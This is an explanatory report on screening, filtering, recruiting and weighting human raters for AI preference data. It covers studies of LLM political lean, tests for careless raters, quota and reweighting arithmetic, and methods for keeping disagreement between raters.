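The other paper that Casper and colleagues cite for the shift tested only ChatGPT, according to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which reviews research using a popular political quiz. Because that paper did not test an earlier version for comparison, it cannot show a change. It placed ChatGPT at about −7 on the quiz's economic scale, where −10 is the furthest left, and about −5 on its social scale, where −10 is the most libertarian.

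### Political lean in recent models

Most recent models still lean left in published tests. Stray and colleagues found that ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models won more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. On a few issues, though, most of the models leaned conservative. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play scenarios, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

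A model with an average near zero is not necessarily moderate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) analysed answers in real political conversations and found that Grok's were conservative on security but liberal on social justice. The other models were predominantly liberal. Three AI models classified the answers, so any lean those three shared could have affected the results.

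Comparisons with Europeans have produced similar results. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 16 questions about politics and the economy with those of European Social Survey respondents. ChatGPT's answers were further left than the position it gave itself on a left–right scale, especially on the environment, civil rights and inequality.

None of these results shows that rater screening caused the lean, because the models were tested after every stage of training. Outsiders also cannot easily match a model's lean to its developer's screening, because Chalkidis found little about raters in recent documentation. Anthropic did not select raters for agreement in its 2022 project, yet the Claude model that Stray and colleagues tested in 2026 also leaned liberal. This is only slight evidence against agreement tests as the main cause, because Anthropic's methods may have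 changed since 2022.

Models from different companies also give surprisingly similar advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families. Even on dilemmas that divided people about evenly, the models agreed at least 83% of the time on average. If each company's choice of raters were the main influence, we might expect more variety, unless the companies chose raters in similar ways. Similar pretraining data or training methods seem at least as likely to explain the agreement.

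### Other explanations for the lean

The best-supported alternative explanation is the text that models learn from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented families of models. The pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the datasets used for later training contained at least 4.5. When the researchers checked the AI classifier that sorted the documents, they found that it missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

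The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. Most of the base models already showed this pattern. No rater had compared outputs for these base models, so screening cannot explain their positions.

This differs from the earlier finding that OpenAI's and AI21's base models were closest to moderates. The models, questions and methods were different, and a position that counts as moderate in Europe may count as left-wing in the United States. A correlation across eight issues also can't prove that the data caused the positions. Still, the result shows that a left-leaning model is not by itself evidence that its raters leaned left.

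*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests training data as a likely cause and finds that a model's political position changes with the language of the question. A single score for a model's politics therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

Instructions to raters could also have an effect. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to favour outputs that avoided biased language about particular groups. A conservative and a liberal who both followed this rule might reject the same joke, and the resulting model could seem more liberal even if OpenAI had admitted every candidate. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no public research had tested how the framing of such instructions affects RLHF.

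Developers also tried to change their models' politics. In July 2025 the White House required AI for government contractors to be "ideologically neutral", and Stray and colleagues say that companies have tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. The political lean that researchers measured in 2026 is therefore what remained after these corrections. Rater screening could have caused a larger selection effect before them, or none at all.

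### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could find out how much screening matters by randomly assigning candidates to differently screened pools and giving every pool the same contested items. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Recruit all the candidates in the same way and randomly divide them into three groups before any of them takes a test. Admit everyone in one group who passes a short attention check. Admit people from another group if they pass an agreement test made up only of checked facts. Give the remaining group an agreement test that also includes contested items.
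2. Give all the admitted raters the same instructions and the same comparisons, some factual and some contested. Collect many votes on each contested item.
3. Train a reward model on an equal number of votes from each pool, starting from the same base model. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Ask people from the target population to judge the answers without knowing which pool produced them.

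Random assignment would make the groups similar at the start. The pretraining data, instructions and company policies would be the same across the pools, so they could not explain a consistent difference between them. To measure the effect of instructions as well, the developer could give half of each pool detailed guidelines and the other half a short definition.

A large developer could afford the first two steps. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two pools on one evenly divided item, it would need about 390 raters in each pool. If every rater in three pools of that size judged 100 items, the developer would need about 117,000 judgements, which would cost about $117,000 at $1 each. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many raters.

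If all three pools split the same way on contested items and the screened pools made fewer factual mistakes, the agreement tests would be working as quality control. If only the pool whose test included contested items split differently, the developer could fix the problem by removing those items from the test. If the pools voted differently but the three finished models behaved alike, screening would matter less for those models than for anyone using the votes as a record of what people prefer.

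## Telling careless raters from raters who disagree

A developer that drops contested items from its tests still has to remove people who click at random or can't do the task, but it can't identify them from their votes alone. Suppose the researchers chose the refusal over the joke about the politician, and a rater chose the joke. The stored triple is the same whether the rater misread the refusal, had no preference and clicked on something to finish the item, or really prefers the joke.

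A vote based on a misreading is an error that a developer should correct or remove. A vote from someone with no preference gives no information about what anyone wants. But a vote from someone who prefers the joke is what preference data are meant to record. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes calling such plausible differences "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

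### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research and psychology to divide raters' responses into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference but answer because the task requires it. A developer should exclude these answers or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** are ones that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. They carry some information, but the same person may answer differently tomorrow. Better questions can help.
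- **Measurement artifacts** come from a confusing task or a misreading. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect a person's values or tastes, though some are only weakly formed. These belong in the training data.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers, and found 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was asked to score a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave it 87 and then 54. A reader could fairly see that answer as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

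These counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers. They also judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

### Comparing raters with one another

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well a developer can filter out careless raters by removing the people whose answers are least like everyone else's. They needed datasets that still included the answers of people the original researchers had identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One was DICES, the safety dataset described earlier, in which 123 raters, including 19 spammers, each judged 350 items on a three-point scale. The other was a survey in which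 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale.

They compared three filters with random removal:

- **Cohen's kappa** scored raters by their average agreement with each of the others.
- **MACE** estimated how often a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. It assumes that every item has one true answer.
- **CrowdTruth** also measured agreement with other raters, but penalized disagreement less on items that divided everyone.

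For each filter, the researchers removed more and more of the lowest-scoring raters. They measured how accurately the filter separated spammers from others, how varied the remaining answers were, and how far they had shifted from the genuine raters' answers.

Removing nobody would classify 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey respondents correctly, since most were not spammers. No filter was more accurate than this on the survey. On DICES, kappa and MACE were more accurate only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best when they removed 2–4%, which is at most five people, although there were 19 spammers. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody, and it reduced the variety of answers fastest. All the filters eventually moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters as they removed more people.

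The filters did poorly partly because most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to be less random than genuine raters, giving nearly the same answer every time. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who clicked at random, all three filters found them fairly well. Only MACE found simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES. Always giving the most common answer can produce high agreement, as it can in a flagging test.

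The original researchers may have misclassified some people. DICES also removed raters partly for giving every conversation the same label, which may help explain why its identifiable spammers gave such repetitive answers. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat unusual answers as evidence of carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their answer patterns. They suggest also using information such as time spent and test questions with known answers, and they ask dataset creators to save the answers they filter out.

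A filter can better distinguish careless raters from those who disagree if it allows for differences between groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true answer for each group of raters, so a minority that consistently differs from the majority does not look incompetent. In simulations, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulated members of each group all held the same opinion, and a real rater who disagrees with most of their own group could still look like a spammer.

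### Checks that do not use the researchers' opinions

The checks below don't require anyone to decide whether the joke or the refusal is better. Each can still exclude careful people, so a developer should look for the signs in the last column before removing anyone.

| Check | What it detects | Whom it may wrongly exclude | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention question, such as an instruction to choose the left-hand output | Clicking without reading | Careful people who slip once or whose device displays the item badly | They do well on factual items |
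| Factual item with a verified answer | Failure to check facts, or lack of the necessary knowledge | People educated elsewhere, or experts who spot a mistake in the reference answer | Failures cluster in one group, or strong candidates all miss the same item |
| Repeated item | Random clicking or the absence of a preference | People with weak preferences | Their answers change only on close comparisons |
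| Reworded item | Reacting to wording instead of content | People who notice a real difference in meaning | Many raters change their answers in the same direction |
| Swapped order | Favouring the output on one side | People who find the outputs about equally good | They switch only on close comparisons |
| Response time | Answering too fast to have read the item | Fast readers and experienced raters | They do well on factual items despite their speed |
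| Written reason | Misreading, or answering a different question | People who write little, or write in a second language | Their short or clumsy reasons refer to real features of the outputs |

A developer should not remove a rater for one wrong answer to an attention question or factual item. If careful people miss 5% of attention questions, requiring ten correct answers out of ten will exclude about 40% of them. Removing only those who miss three or more would exclude about 1% of careful people and still catch about 94% of people who guess at random between two options. Very easy tests are harmless but may achieve little. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gave 202 applicants two questions on English literacy and reading comprehension, and all of them passed.

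Repeating items is the most direct way to find out whether a rater has a stable preference, but researchers rarely do it. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language-processing research report such a check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. At a 5% rate, a rater has to judge about 400 items to produce 20 repeats, so the check suits ongoing work better than an entry test.

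If a developer requires 15 matching answers out of 20 repeated comparisons, only about 2% of raters who answer at random will pass. But someone with a weak but real preference, who chooses the joke 75% of the time, will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25) and will usually fail. It would be fairer to set the threshold using comparisons in which one output is clearly better.

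Repeats can also show that raters who disagree with one another are being careful. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters on overall similarity was fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance). But when raters saw a pair again after a long delay, their new score was always within one point of their first. Random scores would be that close only about half the time.

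A rater may also change their answers because their understanding of the task has changed. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. A filter that removes raters for answering repeated items inconsistently might have dropped both raters just as they were coming to agree.

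*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeating items takes time and money, and that longer sessions can make raters tired and careless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift raters' choices over time. This is a hypothesis, but if raters shifted together, they would still agree with one another. Repeating early items later in the project could reveal the change.

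In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 raters scored how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. Raters' scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

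The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so either the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction or the raters noticed a real difference between the requests. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions, which looks more like individual raters being inconsistent. A developer should rewrite or drop an item like the reactor pair before blaming the raters.

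If a developer repeats an item with the two outputs swapped, a rater who always clicks the left-hand output will contradict themselves every time. The same rater would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same. Swapping the order of repeats requires no extra ratings and catches repetitive clicking that agreement filters often miss.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use a related check when people compare two AI systems. They ask each rater for the chance that system X is better than Y and the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose answers add up to more than 110%. Someone who chose both numbers at random would pass about 60% of the time, so the check works better over several comparisons. It may also exclude people who have clear preferences but find probabilities confusing.

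**Response time and written reasons.** Nobody can read two 250-word outputs in five seconds, but a careful rater may need only a few seconds if the first line of one output contains an obvious error. Minimum response times should therefore depend on the item. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), timing data showed that many workers were rushing through training. Selecting people who wrote more complex reasons had little effect and greatly reduced the number of available workers. Selecting on known-answer questions alone didn't teach people the rules, so the researchers switched to training that combined teaching with a test.

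Reasons are more useful for finding out how a rater understood the question. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people judged whether one statement follows from another, and their explanations showed that they often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the content. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people who used the same type of reasoning on such a task usually chose the same label. Consistency checks cannot detect differences in how raters understand a question, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

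Raters can also check their own reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four raters explain their labels and review the explanations, and treated a label as an error if the rater who gave it did not stand by it. This lets a rater admit a mistake without having to agree with a researcher.

### When a consistency filter changes the result

A filter can change the results without using the researchers' opinions, as the Pew survey showed. The earlier figures from Ghafouri and colleagues are another example. In PluriHarms, a filter reversed the verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points.

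Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. They also simulated majority votes by groups of five raters. Drawing the groups from only the more consistent half, instead of from all the raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing them from only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding these together.

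Some of those changes may be due to chance. PluriHarms includes many borderline prompts by design, with 64% at the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. Using a random half of the raters would probably reverse some verdicts too, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The researchers also measured inconsistency in a way that could penalize careful raters. Instead of using repeated items, they had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. A careful rater might give 10 to a question about keeping children safe online and 95 to a request for help deceiving them, while a stricter rater might give 80 and 95. The first rater would tend to look less consistent for drawing a sensible distinction.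 This could help explain why raters who scored as more consistent also saw more harm.

Such a filter can correct or distort the data, depending on whether the removed raters' answers reflected real preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have firm views about the joke and 70% of them prefer it, while the other 40 toss a coin. The joke gets 62% of the votes. Removing the coin-tossers raises this to 70%, which is a correction if the developer wants to record only the preferences of people who have them.

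Now suppose the other 40 slightly prefer the refusal, each choosing it 60% of the time. The joke gets 58% of the votes. Removing these raters raises this to 70%, as before, but now the filter has removed a real preference. Showing raters the same item twice barely helps distinguish the two cases, because coin-tossers repeat their choice 50% of the time and people with this weak preference do so 52% of the time.

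How the removed raters voted as a group is more informative. If the developer randomises the order of the outputs, raters who choose at random will split about evenly, while those who weakly prefer the refusal will choose it more often. Detecting a 60/40 lean reliably takes a few hundred votes, so the developer would usually have to combine votes from similar items. The wording could still cause a lean, which the developer can test by rewording the item. Demographic data probably won't help, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

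### The case for removing some disagreement

Defenders of screening can reasonably argue that some dissenting answers are mistakes that don't represent any group's views. If a rater overlooks the word "not" and chooses the wrong output, the developer can delete that vote without leaving any group less represented. The same is true of the scores from the rater who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100.

Keeping careless answers can obscure the views of real minorities. If 90% of a group prefers the joke but 30% of the group's raters toss a coin, the data will show only 78% support. Methods that train a model to predict each rater's preferences would also fit noise. Attention questions may not solve this, since Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistencies persist among people who pass them. A developer could add that an agreement test is an easy safeguard, because anyone who matches 85% of the researchers'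 answers has almost certainly read the items.

This is a good argument for removing errors and empty answers. But although a high score on an agreement test shows that a rater was reading, someone can read carefully and still score low. On contested items with two options, a rater with no preference will match about half of the researchers' answers, and a rater who firmly disagrees with the researchers will match fewer.

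Suppose two candidates, Ben and Asha, take a test with 20 factual and 20 contested items. They later see 20 of the items again, with the outputs in the opposite order.

| | Ben | Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers matched | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Contested answers matched | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Total matched | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Same output chosen on repeated items | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

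An agreement test with a 70% threshold rejects both. Ben's results are close to chance on every measure. The developer could check whether he misunderstood the instructions and let him try again on new items, but should remove him if his results don't improve.

Asha is clearly reading the items, because a coin-tosser would repeat at least 19 of 20 answers only about once in 50,000 attempts. She also matches the researchers on contested items less often than a coin-tosser usually would, which suggests that she holds different views. Removing Ben takes away votes that pull every result towards an even split, while removing Asha moves the results towards the researchers' preferences.

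A third candidate might match 19 of the factual answers but have no opinion on the contested items and match 10 of them by luck. This person passes with 29 of 40, or 72.5%, even though the agreement test rejected someone with a clear preference on the contested items.

Asha could answer consistently and still misunderstand what the developer is asking. The developer should read her reasons and, if she has misunderstood a term, explain it and give her new items. If she understands the question and still chooses the joke, a developer collecting preferences should keep her vote. A developer that wants raters to apply its written rule can ask her to follow it, and can fairly remove her if she won't.

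## Recruiting and weighting a broader pool of raters

A developer that keeps raters like Asha will still collect few votes like hers if hardly anyone who shares her views applies. To find out what a population prefers, it has to recruit widely from the start, which involves five decisions:

1. whose preferences the data should represent
2. whether to select raters at random or fill quotas
3. how many raters should judge each item
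4. whether to ask raters for their own opinion or have them apply a rule
5. how to combine their answers.

Three public datasets show how researchers have handled these decisions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 1,500 people's conversations with 21 AI models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of about 233,000 comparisons. DICES, Aroyo and colleagues' set of safety ratings, covers conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

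| | PRISM | DICES (350 conversations) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 104 in the United States, after removals | 3,603 in five countries |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a website for paid research participants | Paid contractors, with quotas for age and ethnicity | A data-labelling company, with demographic targets |
| Task | Score up to four outputs from 1 to 100 | Answer 16 questions about the safety of a reply | Choose the best of four outputs |
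| Raters per item | One | 104 | At least 10 on 2,582 of the prompts |
| Standard | The rater's own, with no guidelines | Listed kinds of harm, bias and misinformation | The rater's own opinion |

### Finding the raters

The target population depends on how the developer will use the data. Zhang and colleagues wanted to represent users of generative AI in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who are probably younger than those countries' adults overall. A government building an assistant for every citizen would need a different pool.

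A developer with an existing product could invite users at random from its own records. Random selection tends to balance even traits nobody thought to measure, if people with different views are about equally likely to accept. Quotas guarantee enough people from small groups, but within each group the developer takes whoever signs up. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, found that random subsets of a community were on average closer to the whole community than demographic subgroups were. A large panel of young graduates is therefore a poor substitute for a smaller panel drawn at random from everyone.

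A developer that uses quotas has to choose which traits to balance. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) propose dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio near 1 means that members agree with outsiders about as often as with one another, so a quota for that group probably matters little. In the earlier example of two groups split 85/15 in opposite directions over the joke, members of the same group agree about 75% of the time, but a member and an outsider agree only about 26%, so the ratio is 2.9. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme.

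Filling the quotas can be difficult. Kirk and colleagues could get samples matched to the census only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and only on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies so that Europeans, who are numerous on Prolific, would not crowd out everyone else. The participants still skew white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

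Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble. The labelling company could usually invite the right mix of people, but not all of them took part. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the raters' written reasons. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers chose a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but could not also balance education.

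Balancing the raters on those three traits did not balance them politically. Among all the American raters, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the balanced American subset, 34% were left-leaning and about 15% right-leaning, a slightly wider gap. To get politically balanced ratings of the joke about the politician, a developer would have to ask raters about their politics and recruit on that basis.

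### Deciding how many raters judge each item

According to Aroyo and colleagues, most projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. If opinion is evenly split, a random sample of 10 raters has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and a sample of 100 has a margin of about 10. Ten ratings are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a 70/30 split from an even one.

A developer collecting 10,000 judgements could ask 100 people about each of 100 items, or one person about each of 10,000. Asking many people about each item measures disagreement well but covers few topics, while asking one person per item covers many topics but makes it hard to tell whether two raters disagree or just judged different items. PRISM has this second problem because participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment combines the two approaches, with some shared prompts that many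 raters judged and others that raters wrote themselves.

The number of people matters even when each provides a lot of data. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, with each panel choosing one AI model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower. Panels made up only of men tended to choose models that served other people less well. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people seemed to do better for the population on average than representative panels of 100, but they left non-white people worse off, which a developer checking only the average would have missed.

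### Choosing what raters see and what to ask them

A representative pool can still give misleading results if the outputs are too similar. If all four outputs refuse to joke about the politician, the 70% of people who want the joke can't express that preference.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem in ordinary sets of four outputs from AI models. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained an output that reflected traditional values, such as religion and family ties, and only 30% contained one that emphasized economic and physical security. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models they fine-tuned on the more varied sets learned the intended values much better. This shows that variety helps a model learn a preference, but an AI judge chose the preferred outputs and scored the results,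 so the researchers didn't test whether variety helps satisfy real users.

The wording of the question matters too. Instructions for Community Alignment told raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." This discourages raters from guessing what the researchers would choose. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found that people's judgements of their community's values differed from the combined personal values of its members. A developer should therefore not ask "Would people here find this offensive?" and report the answers as what people themselves find offensive.

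Community Alignment collected personal opinions but still checked for careless work. In its attention tests, only one of the outputs was related to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the others might be about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The project removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed these or other checks. Auditors also graded the raters' written reasons, which may have counted against people who write awkwardly in English.

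### Comparing differences between and within groups

Demographic groups disagree sharply on some items. In one DICES conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters.

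But across all the DICES conversations, they found no clear difference between most ethnic groups, or between men and women, once they accounted for other traits. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. These estimates are uncertain because the analysis included only 24 East Asian raters of any gender, but they suggest that filling separate quotas for women and for Asian raters could still produce the wrong mix of Asian women.

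In PRISM, people's backgrounds helped predict what they talked about and which models they liked. One model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied a lot. Even when people from different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, individuals differed in which answers they preferred.

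Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of their five countries, about answers to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within each country, and the spread was similar from one country to the next. A developer that recruited the same kind of person in all five countries could therefore still miss much of the disagreement. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose a model's default answer, so it may make people look more divided over typical answers than they are. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, and Indians 35%.

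In DICES, the raters' majority label also differed from the label given by the company's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. A person who always sided with the majority would have matched only 66% of the expert labels and failed an agreement test that required 75%.

The experts wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may well have recognized policy violations that other people missed. Their labels would be reasonable reference answers for a test of Google's policy, but poor ones for a survey of what Americans consider safe. DICES may also understate rater disagreement, because Homan and colleagues report that the team flagged people partly for disagreeing unusually often with other raters, then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone.

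### Reweighting a lopsided pool

To make an underrepresented group's votes count more when training a reward model, a developer multiplies the penalty for each stored pair by the weight assigned to its rater.

Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 89 from group A and 11 from group B, as in the earlier example of a strict agreement test, but the target population is 70% A and 30% B. Each member of A gets a weight of 70/89, or about 0.79, and each member of B gets 30/11, or about 2.73. The weighted votes now have the right proportions, but they give a less precise result because it depends heavily on 11 people. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the loss:

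effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to about 137, so the effective sample size is 10,000/137, or about 73. The weighted pool is roughly as informative as 73 people recruited in the right proportions. On an evenly split question, the margin of error rises from about 10 percentage points to 11.5.

That loss is often acceptable, but it grows quickly as a group gets smaller. The strictest test in the earlier table left only two members of B in every 100 raters. Each would need a weight of 15, and the effective sample size would fall to 20. Either person could move the result by 15 points by changing one answer.

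Reweighting also cannot fix the selection within groups described earlier, because it uses the members of B who passed to represent those who failed. If the test removed everyone in B who would choose the joke, no weighting could produce a vote for it from that group. The developer would have to recruit again with a test that left out the contested items.

### Keeping differences that one reward model loses

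A developer could recruit a perfectly representative pool of raters and still lose most of the variety in their preferences by training one reward model on all the votes. In the earlier example, where 80% of A and 30% of B prefer the refusal, an assistant that always refuses gives 65% of users the answer they prefer. Refusing for A and joking for B would raise that to 77%. The remaining 23% disagree with most of their own group, so the assistant would have to learn their individual preferences.

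*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this limit for direct preference optimization. Raters differ in how much they favour some attribute of an answer, such as length. A single trained model can learn a leaning that raters share but cannot express the differences between them, because it receives no information about who is judging. In a practical example from PRISM, American participants rated the most popular model's answer highest only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside those of up to three other models.

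One way to preserve differences between raters is to model each rater. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, represented each rater with a learned list of numbers and combined it with the numbers representing the text. On three datasets about offensive language, irony and toxicity, this method predicted individual raters' labels better than a model trained on majority votes, by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point accuracy score. Using a separate output layer for each rater did worse than ignoring those differences, probably because some raters had supplied too few labels to train one.

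Ferrara and colleagues instead learn one number per rater for each chosen attribute. With judgements from 227 real raters, their method removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused. But a developer cannot tell from votes alone whether raters have an unhelpful bias towards long answers or users value them. The developer has to decide which preferences to remove, and could use the same method to remove one it merely dislikes.

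A cheaper option is to group raters by how they vote. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped raters who tended to agree, using 40 datasets on hate speech, emotion and sentiment. Models of these groups classified text better than models of individual raters or of the majority vote. However, the researchers scored the models against majority labels, so the results do not show that grouping preserves minority views. A developer can also define groups in advance. In *CommunityBench* (2026), models trained on data from particular communities simulated people's answers more accurately than models given a description of those people's demographics.

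A distributional model predicts how a population's answers will divide instead of choosing a single answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests such a method on questions from international opinion surveys. The method's predictions were between 8.8% and 15.6% closer to the real distributions than those of an earlier method, with the smallest improvement in countries that the paper classes as low-resource. For the joke, an ideal distributional model would predict a 70/30 split. The developer would still have to decide whether the assistant should follow the majority, ask the user or offer both answers.

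All these methods need the individual votes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining them too early can put a "permanent ceiling" on later analysis of subgroups. If a developer stores only the winning output, nobody can recover which raters preferred the other one.

### Widening who writes the standard

Some teams want every rater to apply the same standard, and a broad range of opinions would make their data less consistent. These teams can still involve more people in writing the standard. An agreement test would then measure whether raters understood a standard that a wider group helped write.

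Developers have tried this on a small scale. In its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed parts of that document. Both companies kept the final say, so the public's role was mostly advisory.

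PRISM suggests how far the public might agree on what they want from AI models. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. They were much more divided over how important it was for a model to reflect their values, and the average rating was 54. Each participant also wrote instructions for an ideal assistant, and common themes included factuality, professionalism and harmlessness. Most people could accept those themes and still disagree about what they mean in practice, such as whether a professional assistant should joke about a politician.

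People's stated preferences were also only weakly related to how they later rated the models' answers. A public panel should therefore judge specific cases as well as general principles. A developer could ask the panel to draft a rule, apply it to a set of examples and discuss the ones its members disagree on. If the panel still cannot agree on an example, the developer should clarify the rule or leave that example out of the agreement test. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach different conclusions in a group than they would alone, so recording members' views before and after the discussion would be useful.

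### Objections to a broader pool

A varied pool of raters need not be expensive. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 participants, not counting fees and the researchers' time. Community Alignment paid more, between $28 and $90 an hour. The larger expense is collecting many votes on every item, which a developer can avoid by using large samples only for contested items.

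People who sign up with a labelling company are not a random sample of any population. Quotas do not solve this, as the political imbalance in Community Alignment shows. A developer can measure part of the problem by giving raters a few questions from a high-quality national survey. If their answers differ from the national figures by 15 points, the developer has good reason to doubt that their votes on related items represent the country. The developer can then recruit elsewhere or make weaker claims about whom the data represent.

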